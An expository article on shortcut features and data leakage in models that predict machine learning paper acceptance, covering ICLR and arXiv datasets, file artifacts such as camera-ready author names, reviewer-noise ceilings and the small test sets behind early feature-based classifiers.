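# Shortcut features in models that predict paper acceptance from text

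## The prediction task, its data and what counts as a shortcut

Paper acceptance prediction is the task of predicting, from a research paper alone, whether a conference accepted it. Most of the work concerns machine learning, a field that publishes mainly at conferences. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), posts its rejected submissions online alongside the accepted ones. Models trained on these records do better than chance, though it is less clear what they have learned. A model might detect careful experiments or a new idea, but it might also rely on the word count or on whether authors' names appear at the top of the file.

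A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the model ought to judge. Many candidates are surface cues, meaning properties a program can measure without evaluating the paper's claims, such as word count, number of equations or age of the references.

### From submission to decision

Authors submit an anonymous PDF by a deadline. Three or four reviewers read it, write comments and score it. The authors answer in a rebuttal, often with a revised paper, and reviewers may then change their scores. A more senior reviewer weighs the discussion in a meta-review, and the conference decides. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, a study that trains acceptance predictors on machine learning papers, write this path as a chain:

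$$X_0 \rightarrow Y_1 \rightarrow Y_2 \rightarrow X_{\text{reb}} \rightarrow R \rightarrow Y_3 \rightarrow Z$$

Here $X_0$ is the submission, $Y_1$ the first reviews, $Y_2$ the rebuttal, $X_{\text{reb}}$ the revised paper, $R$ the revised reviews, $Y_3$ the meta-review and $Z$ the decision. After acceptance, authors upload a camera-ready version that carries their names.

Journals follow much the same process, with an editor in charge. Lin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Automated scholarly paper review*, point out that criteria differ between venues, so one journal can reject a manuscript that another accepts unchanged. An "accepted" label therefore applies only to a particular venue and year.

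Most of the data comes from ICLR because it releases reviews and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. It uses OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews and discussion. In recent years, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018) has made rejected papers public only if their authors agree.

Even ICLR does not keep every version public. When Konan and colleagues checked, they found original submissions for 2020 to 2023 but none for 2024 to 2026, and the accepted papers from 2024 were available only as camera-ready files. The anonymous version they could get most consistently was the last one from the rebuttal period. Their predictor therefore estimates $p(Z \mid X_{\text{reb}})$ rather than $p(Z \mid X_0)$. This matters because a reviewer may have asked for an extra experiment or a longer appendix that appears in the rebuttal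 version.

### What the model reads

The task's only input is the paper $x$. A classifier predicts accept or reject, usually from an acceptance score, which is the probability of acceptance that the trained model assigns to the paper. A regressor predicts a number, such as the reviewers' average score.

Many published figures for "acceptance prediction" come from models given something other than the paper's text, so they are not comparable with figures from models given the paper itself. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, trained models on ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2024 and tested them on 2025. The best model given the reviewers' numerical scores reached 91% accuracy, and a rule that accepts any paper with an average score above 5.8 reached 90.65%. No model given the text of the reviews without the scores exceeded 81%. Wen attributes the lower accuracy to politeness, since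 reviews of rejected papers still contained more positive than negative words.

These models are given a paper's reviews but not the paper itself, so all they have left to predict is how the conference turned three or four opinions into one decision. That is reasonable to study, but high accuracy on this task is no evidence that a model can judge research.

### PeerRead and the later ICLR corpora

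*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public dataset of peer reviews for research. It holds 14.7K papers in five sections, including ACL and CoNLL, which are computational linguistics conferences, and arXiv, a server where authors post papers before or without review.

| Section | Papers | Accepted | Rejected | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
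| NIPS 2013–2017 | 2,420 | 2,420 | 0 | 9,152 |
| ICLR 2017 | 427 | 172 | 255 | 1,304 |
| ACL 2017 | 137 | 88 | 49 | 275 |
| CoNLL 2016 | 22 | 11 | 11 | 39 |
| arXiv 2007–2017 | 11,778 | 2,891 | 8,887 | none |

Only part of this data suits the task. NIPS attached reviews to accepted papers only, so its section has no rejected papers, and pooling it with the others could teach a model that NIPS formatting means acceptance. The ACL and CoNLL sections total 159 papers. Authors and reviewers volunteered them, which probably explains why 64% of the ACL papers were accepted.

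The arXiv section is large, but its labels are inferred. Kang and colleagues labelled a preprint accepted if it matched a paper in the proceedings of one of their target venues. They labelled it "probably rejected" if it appeared within a month of those venues' deadlines and matched nothing. Such a paper is an implied reject, and its authors may never have submitted it to the venue. Only the ICLR section, with 427 papers, includes every submission and a real decision for each.

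Besides predicting acceptance, Kang and colleagues used regression on the ICLR and ACL sections to predict a paper's scores for single aspects, such as clarity or originality. They trained one variant on the paper's text, one on the review's text and one on both. Only the variant that uses the paper's text alone fits the task as defined here.

ICLR has since grown to 11,603 submissions in 2025, and later corpora draw on that growth. Wen collected about 30,000 submissions from 2021 to 2025 and counted papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as rejects. Konan and colleagues built a set of 24,888 papers from 2020 to 2026, excluding 2024, with half of them accepted. Two thirds of these papers are from 2025 and 2026, so whatever reviewers happened to favour in those years strongly affects what a model learns from the set. Konan and colleagues also assembled 83,656 papers from arXiv,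 again with implied rejects.

### Reading an accuracy figure

These conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third of submissions, so a program that rejects everything is right most of the time. Its accuracy is called the majority baseline. In Kang and colleagues' test data, the baseline is 57.6% for ICLR 2017 and 92.1% for arXiv papers in the artificial intelligence category. Their best classifier scored 92.6% in that category, only 0.5 percentage points above the baseline. Wen's figures should also be compared with the baseline. ICLR accepted about 32% of the 2025 papers in that corpus, so rejecting all of them would score about 68%.

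A balanced test set removes part of the difficulty. It holds as many accepted as rejected papers, and guessing scores 50%. But figures from balanced and natural sets do not compare directly. Write $R_A$ for the share of accepted papers that a classifier gets right, $R_R$ for the share of rejected papers it gets right, and $\pi$ for the acceptance rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi R_A + (1-\pi) R_R .$$

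A classifier with $R_A = R_R = 0.7$ scores 70% on any mix of papers. On a balanced set, that is 20 points better than guessing. At a conference that accepts 30% of papers, it is no more accurate than rejecting everything, and only half of the papers it predicts will be accepted actually are. The classifier carries information in both cases, but a single accuracy reported without a baseline doesn't show how much.

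AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher acceptance score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can have a decent AUC and poor accuracy if it ranks papers sensibly but predicts acceptance far too often. For regressors, the counterpart of the majority baseline is predicting the average score for every paper, and a regressor's error is hard to interpret without comparing it with that baseline's error.

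### How noisy the label is

A paper's content only partly determines whether it is accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the review process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If they had accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rate, they would have disagreed on about 36%.

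Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The estimate is uncertain because so few papers were accepted, and the authors' own analysis gives a range of just under 40% to a little over 60%.

They trace the disagreement to the reviewers' scores, which they model as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

The score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ is the sum of a part common to all reviewers (fitted variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness or leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's private opinion of that paper (1.27). After harshness is removed, about half of the remaining variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share.

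NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. Rerunning the review process would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

Konan and colleagues turn the 2021 figures into a rough ceiling for any model that reads only the paper. Give each paper a probability $p$ that a committee accepts it, and treat each committee's decision as an independent toss of a coin with that bias. The mean of $p$ is the acceptance rate, which they take to be 0.26. Two committees split on a paper with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the mean of that is the disagreement rate, 0.23. Because $\mathbb{E}[2p(1-p)] = 2\mathbb{E}[p] - 2\mathbb{E}[p^2]$,

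$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \frac{0.52 - 0.23}{2} = 0.145, \qquad \text{Var}(p) = 0.145 - 0.26^2 \approx 0.077 .$$

They then assume that $p$ follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean and variance determine its parameters, $\alpha \approx 0.39$ and $\beta \approx 1.10$. The resulting density is highest near 0 and falls towards 1.

The best possible predictor knows every paper's $p$ but not the outcome of the random draw that decides acceptance. At the natural acceptance rate, it predicts "accept" when $p$ exceeds 0.5 and is right 83.3% of the time. A balanced set has a higher share of accepted papers, so the best cut-off drops to 0.26. $p$ follows Beta(1.39, 1.10) among accepted papers and Beta(0.39, 2.10) among rejected ones. Accuracy on the balanced set is the average of the share of accepted papers above the cut-off and the share of rejected papers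 below it, which is 80.2%.

Konan and colleagues call this a soft reference point, and it is less precise than the decimal suggests, because the acceptance and disagreement rates do not determine how acceptance chances are distributed across submissions. If 53% of submissions have no chance and each of the rest has a 56% chance, both rates stay the same, but the balanced ceiling is 86%. If instead about 10% are certain to get in, 30% have no chance, and the remaining 60% each have a 26% chance, the rates are again the same, but the ceiling falls to 70%.

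The inputs to this estimate are also uncertain. The papers that went to two committees in 2021 had an acceptance rate of 22.7%, not 26%, and a beta curve fitted to that figure gives a ceiling of about 79%. The estimate applies data from one year of NeurIPS to ICLR. Their best model scores 68% on ICLR papers, which could be close to the best possible from the paper alone or well below it.

Wen's 91% from reviewer scores is above the ceiling but doesn't contradict it, because the scores already reflect the chance element in review. The paper alone doesn't contain that information, so a model that reached 90% from it on real decisions would deserve suspicion. The file would probably contain something that reveals the outcome.

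### Two senses of "shortcut"

Imagine a paper submitted to ICLR 2021 on training graph neural networks (models for data in the form of networks) with less memory. The idea is modest, and the saving disappears on large graphs, which the authors did not try. The paper also has a twenty-page appendix of proofs that don't bear on the main claim. A model trained on that year's decisions gives the paper an acceptance score of 0.8. Suppose it does so because papers on graphs and papers with long appendices both did well in 2021.

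By 2025 graphs have gone out of fashion, and the topic no longer helps predict acceptance. The cue was spurious relative to the label, because it correlated with acceptance in one set of papers but fails in another year or at another venue. The model's predictions get worse, which anyone who tests it on new decisions will notice.

The appendix is a different case. Suppose reviewers take a long appendix as a sign of thoroughness, and do so in both 2021 and 2025 and at both ICLR and NeurIPS. Appendix length then reliably predicts acceptance but still doesn't track research quality. New test data won't reveal this, because the labels themselves reward long appendices. Using appendix length is appropriate for forecasting the committee's decision. It is a problem only when someone reads the acceptance score as a measure of how good the research is.

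The word "shortcut" covers two faults that need different tests. Testing on decisions from another year or venue will catch a cue that is spurious relative to the label. Catching a cue that reviewers do reward requires something from outside the label, such as an edit that pads the appendix without changing the research. A cue can have both faults if reviewers reward it a little and the training data exaggerate its effect. In some papers, the same cue is not a shortcut. An appendix that proves the main theorem, for example, is part of the research.

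Cortes and Lawrence make the same distinction between consistency and correctness for committees. If two committees both accepted papers by the number of references, they would agree perfectly but both be wrong. The noise ceiling therefore cannot be used to separate merit from habit either, since whatever reviewers reliably reward counts towards the predictable part of the decision.

It is hard to say how far real decisions depart from quality. Among the 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, they found a weak correlation (0.22). These results suggest a gap between decisions and quality but don't prove one, because citations are a flawed measure of merit and any correlation shrinks when one looks only at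 accepted papers.

NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, a blog post on a companion experiment, describes co-authors who disagree about the quality of their own papers, and raises the possibility that there is no objectively right answer. Anyone who says a cue doesn't track quality therefore has to say which measure of quality they mean.

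## Files that give away the decision

A file artifact is a trace in a document that depends on the acceptance decision or on where the file came from. No measure of research quality would include one. For instance, the authors' names on a camera-ready version are added after the decision, so they can't have influenced it. A model that relies on file artifacts will look accurate as long as its test papers come from the same collection as its training papers, but it will fail on new submissions, which carry no trace of a decision because none has been made.

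### Copies from different stages of review

Authors preparing a camera-ready version add their affiliations, thank their funders and often link to code that would have identified them during anonymous review. Rejected papers have no camera-ready version. If a researcher downloads the final PDF of every paper, accepted and rejected papers can differ from the first page on.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) contains an example. It describes a system that carries out machine learning research, writes it up, and grades the results with an automated reviewer. The system's developers tested the reviewer on papers from ICLR 2022. They list as a limitation that the rejected papers were original submissions, while only camera-ready copies of the accepted papers were available. Konan and colleagues, who later went through OpenReview year by year, list anonymous versions of the accepted 2022 papers as public,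 so the mismatch may have been avoidable.

The way a dataset extracts its text can also separate accepted papers from rejected ones. Most machine learning authors write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many post the source on arXiv. If a dataset uses the source where it is available and the PDF elsewhere, commands such as `\cite` remain in some papers and not in others. A model can use these commands as a shortcut if they remain more often in one class. In the 2024 part of the dataset behind DeepReview, a family of models trained to write reviews and reach a decision, they remain in 78.7% of accepted papers and 41.2% of rejected ones, perhaps because accepted papers are more likely to have their source posted.

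Those two percentages come from an audit by Konan and colleagues, who searched several collections, including their own, for six traces of identity or source. Each cell below gives the percentage of accepted papers with the trace, then the percentage of rejected papers with it.

| Collection | LaTeX or Markdown source | Author names | Affiliation before abstract | Acknowledgements section | Affiliation in acknowledgements | GitHub link in abstract |
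|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReview 2024 | 78.7 / 41.2 | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 16.4 / 2.8 | 4.4 / 1.1 | 4.0 / 0.5 |
| DeepReview 2025 | 53.0 / 37.8 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 4.9 / 2.8 | 1.3 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| AI Scientist 2022 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0.6 | 53.8 / 0 | 74.5 / 2.8 | 48.9 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Raw ICLR 2024 | 0 / 0 | 99.7 / 0.4 | 51.1 / 0.04 | 73.9 / 1.7 | 31.8 / 0.1 | 22.5 / 1.1 |
| PaperScorer's selected years | 0.01 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.92 / 1.73 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0 / 0 |

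These percentages translate directly into accuracy. Suppose a program predicts acceptance whenever it finds a trace, and the trace appears in a share $a$ of accepted papers and a share $r$ of rejected ones. On a balanced test set its accuracy is

$$\frac{a + (1 - r)}{2}.$$

Guessing the decision from author names, without reading the paper, is 99.7% accurate in the AI Scientist set. Guessing from LaTeX source is about 69% accurate in DeepReview 2024. The best PaperScorer model scores 68% on cleaned ICLR papers after training on more than 20,000 of them. The last two figures were measured on different sets of papers, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that a moderate leak could produce a respectable-looking result.

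In a balanced sample of DeepReview 2024, a program that checked only for an acknowledgements section would reach only about 57% accuracy, because most accepted papers don't have one. But 85% of the papers that do have one would be accepted papers. A model that combines many clues could therefore make very confident predictions for a minority of papers while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

### What the audit implies for published accuracies

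The audit shows that a model could recover the label from these files, but not that any particular model did. The reviewer in *The AI Scientist* is a general language model working from a prompt. Its developers did not fit it to the ICLR labels, so it could not have learned from them that names go with acceptance. It might still have favoured papers with a well-known affiliation at the top, which would probably have inflated its accuracy by an unknown amount. A model that used the names consistently would score close to 99.7% on this set, so one that scores far lower mostly ignored them.

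Training on a leaky collection carries more risk. Konan and colleagues ran two DeepReview models on their own cleaned ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, where the LaTeX trace is practically absent. The larger model scored 64.9% and the smaller one 59.7%, so the larger model has learned something that doesn't depend on the trace. The audit doesn't test how much the trace adds on DeepReview's own test papers, which would require stripping the leftover commands from those papers and scoring them again. Rankings of models on a leaky set are also unsafe, because the top model may only be better at detecting the leak.

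### Papers that nobody rejected

A dataset can also be flawed because its "rejected" papers never went through the decision being predicted. In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) wanted to train a classifier on the appearance of computer vision papers. Because he had no access to rejected papers, he used 1,503 workshop papers instead, alongside 5,618 papers from the main conferences CVPR and ICCV. Both groups were published versions from the same open-access site, so the presence of author names did not separate them.

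In Huang's dataset, the header on the first page gave away the decision. With headers left in, his classifier reached 100% accuracy on both training and test papers, even though he had shrunk each whole paper to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, in which the headers barely differed. He then removed the headers and, because some workshops had a six-page limit, dropped every paper shorter than seven pages. Konan and colleagues criticise the dataset for its short workshop papers and distinct headers without mentioning either step, so their criticism is too strong.

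The cleaning did not remove every clue. A seven-page paper still left a blank space where the eighth page would go. After the cleaning, the classifier scored 92% on papers from CVPR 2018, where calling every paper a conference paper would have scored 80%. Huang also acknowledges a more basic problem that no cleaning can fix. Some of the workshop papers had also been accepted at the main conference, and others had never been submitted there. The 92% therefore measures how well appearance separates conference papers from workshop papers, which may not resemble the papers that CVPR rejected.

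Implied rejects raise the same doubt on a larger scale. Kang and colleagues labeled a paper "probably rejected" only if it had no match, was dated near a deadline, was in one of three arXiv categories (language, learning or artificial intelligence), had no listing outside computer science, and appeared on the same day as at least one accepted paper.

They then checked for accepted papers that their matching had missed. Some authors note on arXiv where a paper will appear, and 364 papers had a note that mentioned acceptance and one of the target venues. The matching had labelled 352 of them accepted. Of the other 12, only one was a real error, caused by a change of title, and the rest had gone to venues outside the target list. So the matching rarely labels an accepted paper as rejected. The check doesn't show whether the 8,887 implied rejects were ever submitted to the target venues. Some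 could be technical reports or papers meant for other venues, and a model may learn to recognise those rather than weak submissions.

Konan and colleagues use a stricter rule for their arXiv set. An implied reject must use the LaTeX template of a conference they cover, pass filters that drop workshop and short papers, and be missing from that conference's proceedings. The template is some evidence that the authors meant to submit there, though people also use templates for papers they never submit. Labels from this rule are better than labels from a date window, but they are still guesses.

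### The attempt to repair ICLR 2024

Konan and colleagues used camera-ready copies of the accepted ICLR 2024 papers and rebuttal versions of the rejected ones. To try to keep the files from revealing the decision, they deleted names, affiliations, acknowledgements and code links from the text and painted the same regions white in the page images.

Text models mostly performed well on the masked papers, but a vision model, which reads images of the pages, still did unusually well on those from 2024. A block of names and affiliations takes up more room than an anonymous header, and covering it with a white rectangle doesn't remove the extra space, so the text below sits lower on the page. The researchers found that the introduction started at about the same average height in accepted and rejected papers in every year except 2024. They think inserted GitHub links and gaps left by the masking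 contributed to the shift. They excluded 2024 from both training and testing.

Konan and colleagues had the LaTeX source for their arXiv papers, so they removed the identifying passages there and recompiled each paper in the conference's anonymous format. Unlike blanking out a name, this produced the page that would have existed without it, because LaTeX laid out the text afresh for both classes.

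The ICLR 2024 set might still be rebuilt from anonymous versions if OpenReview's archive is complete. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), who studied ICLR 2024 and 2025 in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, state that the archived versions of submitted PDFs are public. But *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) states that ICLR does not preserve the PDFs reviewers first read. Kargaran and colleagues were studying scores rather than PDFs, so they may never have tried to collect the old files.

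### What remains in the cleaned files

The low percentages for PaperScorer's selected years cover only the six traces in the audit, not the changes authors make during review. The ICLR files date from the rebuttal period, so some contain revisions in coloured text, as Konan and colleagues note. Authors use the colour to point reviewers to changes. ICLR also raises the page limit after submission, from nine pages to ten in 2023 and from nine to eleven in 2026. Konan and colleagues filter papers by length in each year, but a length filter can't remove a page that an author added within the limit.

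Revisions would give away the decision only if they differed between accepted and rejected papers, and some evidence suggests they do. Kargaran and colleagues report that ICLR 2025 accepted 56% of papers whose average score rose after the rebuttal and 8% of those whose score stayed the same. Authors joined the discussion of 96% of the reviews whose score rose, against 66% of those whose score didn't change. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that accepted papers had significantly more pages and more revisions than rejected ones.

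A plausible inference is that authors with poor first reviews often give up, while those with a chance of acceptance revise heavily. Coloured text would then carry information about the first reviews, which the original submission couldn't contain. A forecast of the decision may fairly use a new experiment added in a rebuttal, because it is part of the paper that the committee finally judged. But the forecast shouldn't use the blue colour that marks the experiment as new.

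Nobody seems to have measured the effect, but Konan and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence about coloured revisions. Colour reaches a vision model but is lost when a program extracts the text. Their vision model beats their text model by 2.3 percentage points on ICLR and by 3.3 points on arXiv, where the recompiled papers have no coloured revisions. Vision therefore has an advantage even without them. These results don't rule out an effect from added text and pages, which reach both kinds of model.

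The other comparison is between 2025 and 2026 papers. ICLR cut the 2026 rebuttal short, with no discussion between authors and reviewers, so the 2026 papers presumably contain fewer revisions. The vision model's accuracy fell from 70.9% on 2025 papers to 66.5% on 2026 papers. This could be because revisions had been helping the model, or because the 2026 decisions were harder to predict, since the gap in average rating between accepted and rejected papers also shrank that year, from 1.67 to 1.44 points.

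Konan and colleagues report that accuracy also dropped for prompted models. That would be evidence against a leak, since those models had no labels to learn it from. But in their separate figures for ICLR, the accuracy of GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, rose from 61% to 65%. With 339 and 495 papers, that rise could easily be chance, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against a leak.

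For papers from 2020 to 2023, OpenReview has public files of both the original submission and the rebuttal version. A direct test would be to give a model both versions of each paper and see whether the acceptance score rises more for papers that were later accepted. Repeating the test with all the text turned black would show how much of the difference comes from colour.

The arXiv set contains similar clues to the decision. Its accepted papers were uploaded after review, whereas its implied rejects may never have been reviewed. Recompiling the papers makes their pages look alike but keeps any passages added to satisfy reviewers. The best PaperScorer model scores 77.5% on arXiv papers, about nine points more than on ICLR. Part of this gap comes from the larger training set, since accuracy falls to 71.5% when the arXiv set is cut to about the size of the ICLR set. The remaining three points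 might come from the post-review versions, from implied rejects that were never serious candidates, or from differences between conferences.

The result on papers from AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, deserves particular suspicion. The fine-tuned vision model is right nearly 90% of the time, above the rough ceiling of 80% for real decisions, while the best prompted models are close to chance. Konan and colleagues rule out length as the cause, since accepted and rejected AAAI papers are equally long, but they offer no other explanation. A trace of the decision in the AAAI files would produce this large lead if models could discover the trace only by training on labels. An odd pool of implied rejects could also produce the lead.

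### Keeping to one version

Whether a dataset has these problems depends on which version of each paper its makers downloaded, and they don't always say. Kang and colleagues specify that they took the first arXiv version. That limits later edits, but an accepted paper first posted after the decision would still be in its finished form. For ICLR 2017, they don't specify the version or whether the PDFs name the authors. Konan and colleagues list the submission, rebuttal and camera-ready versions from that year as public, so Kang and colleagues could have used any of them.

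The presence of author names would separate accepted from rejected ICLR 2017 papers almost perfectly if the submissions were anonymous and the accepted copies camera-ready, but not if every submission named its authors. Kang and colleagues' classifier scored 65.3%, far too low for a model that used such a leak. It did use the number of authors as a feature, and that number differs between the classes in other data. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* gives averages of 4.80 authors for accepted papers and 4.27 for rejected ones. The choice of version could also affect features such as the presence of an appendix, which authors may add after review.

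The simplest remedy is to use the first submitted version of both accepted and rejected papers. *Re2* (2025) presents a dataset built this way, with 19,926 initial submissions and 70,668 reviews from 24 conferences and 21 workshops between 2017 and 2025. Its rebuttals and discussions form a separate part, linked to 14,830 initial submissions. Training on the submissions alone should therefore avoid coloured revisions and author names from camera-ready versions.

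The principle probably limits the size of such a dataset. Kargaran and colleagues collected review data for 19,077 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 alone, nearly as many as *Re2* has from all 45 of its venues. Mixing venues also means that a workshop's format can predict acceptance if workshops accept a larger share of their papers. Balancing accepted and rejected papers within each venue would remove that cue.

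If a conference doesn't keep the original submissions, researchers have to download them before revised versions replace them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* collected ICLR 2026 papers after the decisions were public but before revised versions appeared. The study needed the originals because it compared machine-written reviews with human ones, and a reviewer who gets the revised paper can't find faults that have already been fixed. The sample has only 29 rejected and 21 accepted papers. The study also obtained the original manuscripts of 31 *Nature Communications* papers from a site where authors may post them on submission, but the journal doesn't publish its rejected papers, so this set contains only accepted ones.

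They describe their ICLR files as the versions that reviewers saw. Konan and colleagues also downloaded their 2026 files before the camera-ready stage, but they classify those files as rebuttal versions and list the initial submissions as unavailable. Both descriptions could be accurate if few authors had uploaded a revision by then, which is possible because the rebuttal was shortened.

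## Classifiers built on counted features

Even when the files contain no trace of the decision, a model can use surface features, such as a paper's length or number of theorems, to predict acceptance. One way to test how predictive these features are is to train a classifier on little else. A program counts references, equations and words, and a statistical model learns which counts are associated with acceptance. Such a classifier can't follow an argument, so its accuracy roughly measures how well a model can predict acceptance without understanding the research.

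### The PeerRead classifier

Kang and colleagues gave their classifier two groups of features. The first group has 22 coarse features, such as title length, number of references, average sentence length and whether the paper has an appendix. Several record whether the abstract contains a particular term, such as "neural", "novel" or "state of the art". The second group represents the wording of the abstract, either as word counts or as averages of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. The classifier receives no other information about the paper's method or results.

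Some feature definitions are imprecise. The full feature list defines the equation feature as the number of references to equations, but the results describe it as the number of equations. A paper with forty displayed formulas and no references to them, such as "Equation 3", would have a value of zero under the first definition and a high value under the second.

They tried nine types of classifier, including logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and a small neural network, and tuned the settings by cross-validation on the training papers. They don't say which one performed best, but they publish its coefficients, which suggests that it was a linear model, one that computes a weighted sum of the features.

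| Test papers | Majority baseline (%) | Best classifier (%) | Lead (points) | Share of baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 7.7 | 18% |
| arXiv, computation and language | 68.9 | 75.7 | 6.8 | 22% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 67.9 | 70.7 | 2.8 | 9% |
| arXiv, artificial intelligence | 92.1 | 92.6 | 0.5 | 6% |

The ICLR row matters most because it uses actual rejection decisions. The language papers show a similar lead, but their rejections are only inferred.

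The presence of author names now seems less likely to have revealed the decision in the ICLR files. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021) describes ICLR 2017 as single-blind, meaning reviewers knew who the authors were. If so, both accepted and rejected papers would have carried names.

### How many papers the ablations rest on

Kang and colleagues ran feature ablations, removing one feature at a time, retraining the best model and measuring how far its test accuracy fell. On ICLR 2017, removing the appendix feature lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. Removing any one of three other features lowered it by 3.8 points: the number of theorems, the number of equations, or the average length of text before a citation. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points without the feature for the phrase "state of the art" in the abstract, and by 2.5 points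 without the number of recent references.

These effects were measured on a tiny test set, though they look large for a model that leads its baseline by 7.7 points. Kang and colleagues state that they put 5% of each section into the test set, which would be about 21 of ICLR's 427 papers. Fytas and colleagues, who worked with the same data, list 349 training papers, 40 validation papers and 38 test papers (15 accepted and 23 rejected).

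| Feature removed | Drop (points) | In papers, if the test set has 21 | In papers, if it has 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix | 5.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Number of theorems | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of equations | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Text before a citation | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| "State of the art" in abstract | 3.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Recent references | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The largest drop in the table is about two papers. Suppose removing the appendix feature turned two correct predictions into errors and changed nothing else. If the feature were useless and each change were equally likely to help or hurt, both changes would go in the same direction half the time. The table also shows only the six largest drops. With at least 22 features to remove, a few drops of one or two papers are likely even if none of the features matters.

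The fractions point to a further problem, because a single test run can't lose 1.4 papers. The headline figures don't fit either. Rejecting all 38 papers would score 60.5%, not 57.6%, and no whole number of papers out of 38 gives 65.3%. By contrast, the accuracies of 86.84% and 89.47% that Fytas and colleagues report for their own models, which read reviews, are exactly 33 and 34 papers out of 38. (Their majority baseline, 59.52%, has the same problem as Kang and colleagues' figures.)

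The published figures nearly fit an evaluation on the validation and test sets combined. Together these contain 78 papers, of which 45 (57.69%) are rejected, and 51 correct predictions would give 65.38% accuracy. Both percentages match the published ones if the extra digits were cut off instead of rounded. Drops of 3.8 and 2.5 points would then be three papers and two. But 5.4 and 3.5 points still match no whole number of papers, so Kang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a split that differs from the one they released. Even on 78 papers, the appendix effect would be about four papers, which could be chance, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

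If the test set did have 38 papers, 65.3% is about 25 correct predictions, two more than rejecting every paper would get. The 95% margin of error is about 15 points, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier learned anything useful.

The arXiv ablations use more papers. Kang and colleagues trained one model for all three categories, and it scored 79.1%. About 75.5% of the whole arXiv section is labeled "probably rejected", so the model probably beats always guessing that label by three or four points. The largest drop, 1.4 points, came from removing the length of text before a citation. Removing the number of unique words lowered the score by 1.1 points, and removing any one of four other features lowered it by 1.0: theorems, mentions of references, title length and the word "neural" in the abstract. If the test set holds 5% of the section, a drop of one point is about six papers.

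Two features, theorems and text before citations, appear in both top-six lists. This overlap is weak evidence of replication, because two random picks of six from 22 features would share 1.6 features on average.

### Accuracies reported from 2019 to 2021

Other researchers soon built similar classifiers and reported higher numbers. Hu (2023), in *Impact factor analysis report of paper acceptance at ICLR*, summarises three of them but gives no majority baseline for any.

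Skorikov and Momen reported 81% accuracy in 2020 with a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. How good that is depends on the share of rejected papers in the data. If the share matched PeerRead's ICLR section, rejecting every paper would score about 60%, or 21 points lower. If it matched PeerRead's arXiv section, the gap would be five or six points.

In 2021, Joshi and colleagues reported 85% accuracy with a decision tree, using features such as the number of references and counts of machine learning terms. Their data had 70 accepted and 100 rejected papers, so always predicting rejection would be right about 59% of the time. If they kept a fifth of the papers for testing, 85% is 29 correct out of 34, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%. The reported accuracy is also above the ceiling of roughly 80% that Konan and colleagues estimated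 for balanced data, given the noise in committees' decisions. The small test set seems a likelier explanation for this than a decision tree that can actually exceed the ceiling.

In 2019, Ghosh and colleagues applied 14 supervised models to ICLR 2017 papers and reached 65% accuracy, practically the same as Kang and colleagues. About 60% of that year's papers were rejected, so both teams scored about five points above a baseline that rejects every paper. They used different features but the same 427 papers, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

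Hu also compared acceptance rates for the seven most common keywords at ICLR 2021. The rate was 51% for papers with the keyword "Generalization" and 16% for papers with "Deep Learning". Hu concludes that detailed keywords improve a paper's chances, but the comparison doesn't control for anything else, and "Generalization" isn't a very detailed keyword. Still, the 35-point gap shows why a classifier that uses only the words of an abstract might beat its baseline.

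### The 2026 feature probe

Konan and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data before they trained any large model. They call it a feature probe, a simple model used to show how much a set of features can predict. They fitted one logistic regression to their ICLR papers and another to their arXiv papers, each with 60 features. Many of the features resemble those of 2018. Others count topic vocabulary, hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", or words of praise such as "impressive". They left out author names, venue labels and reviewers' ratings.

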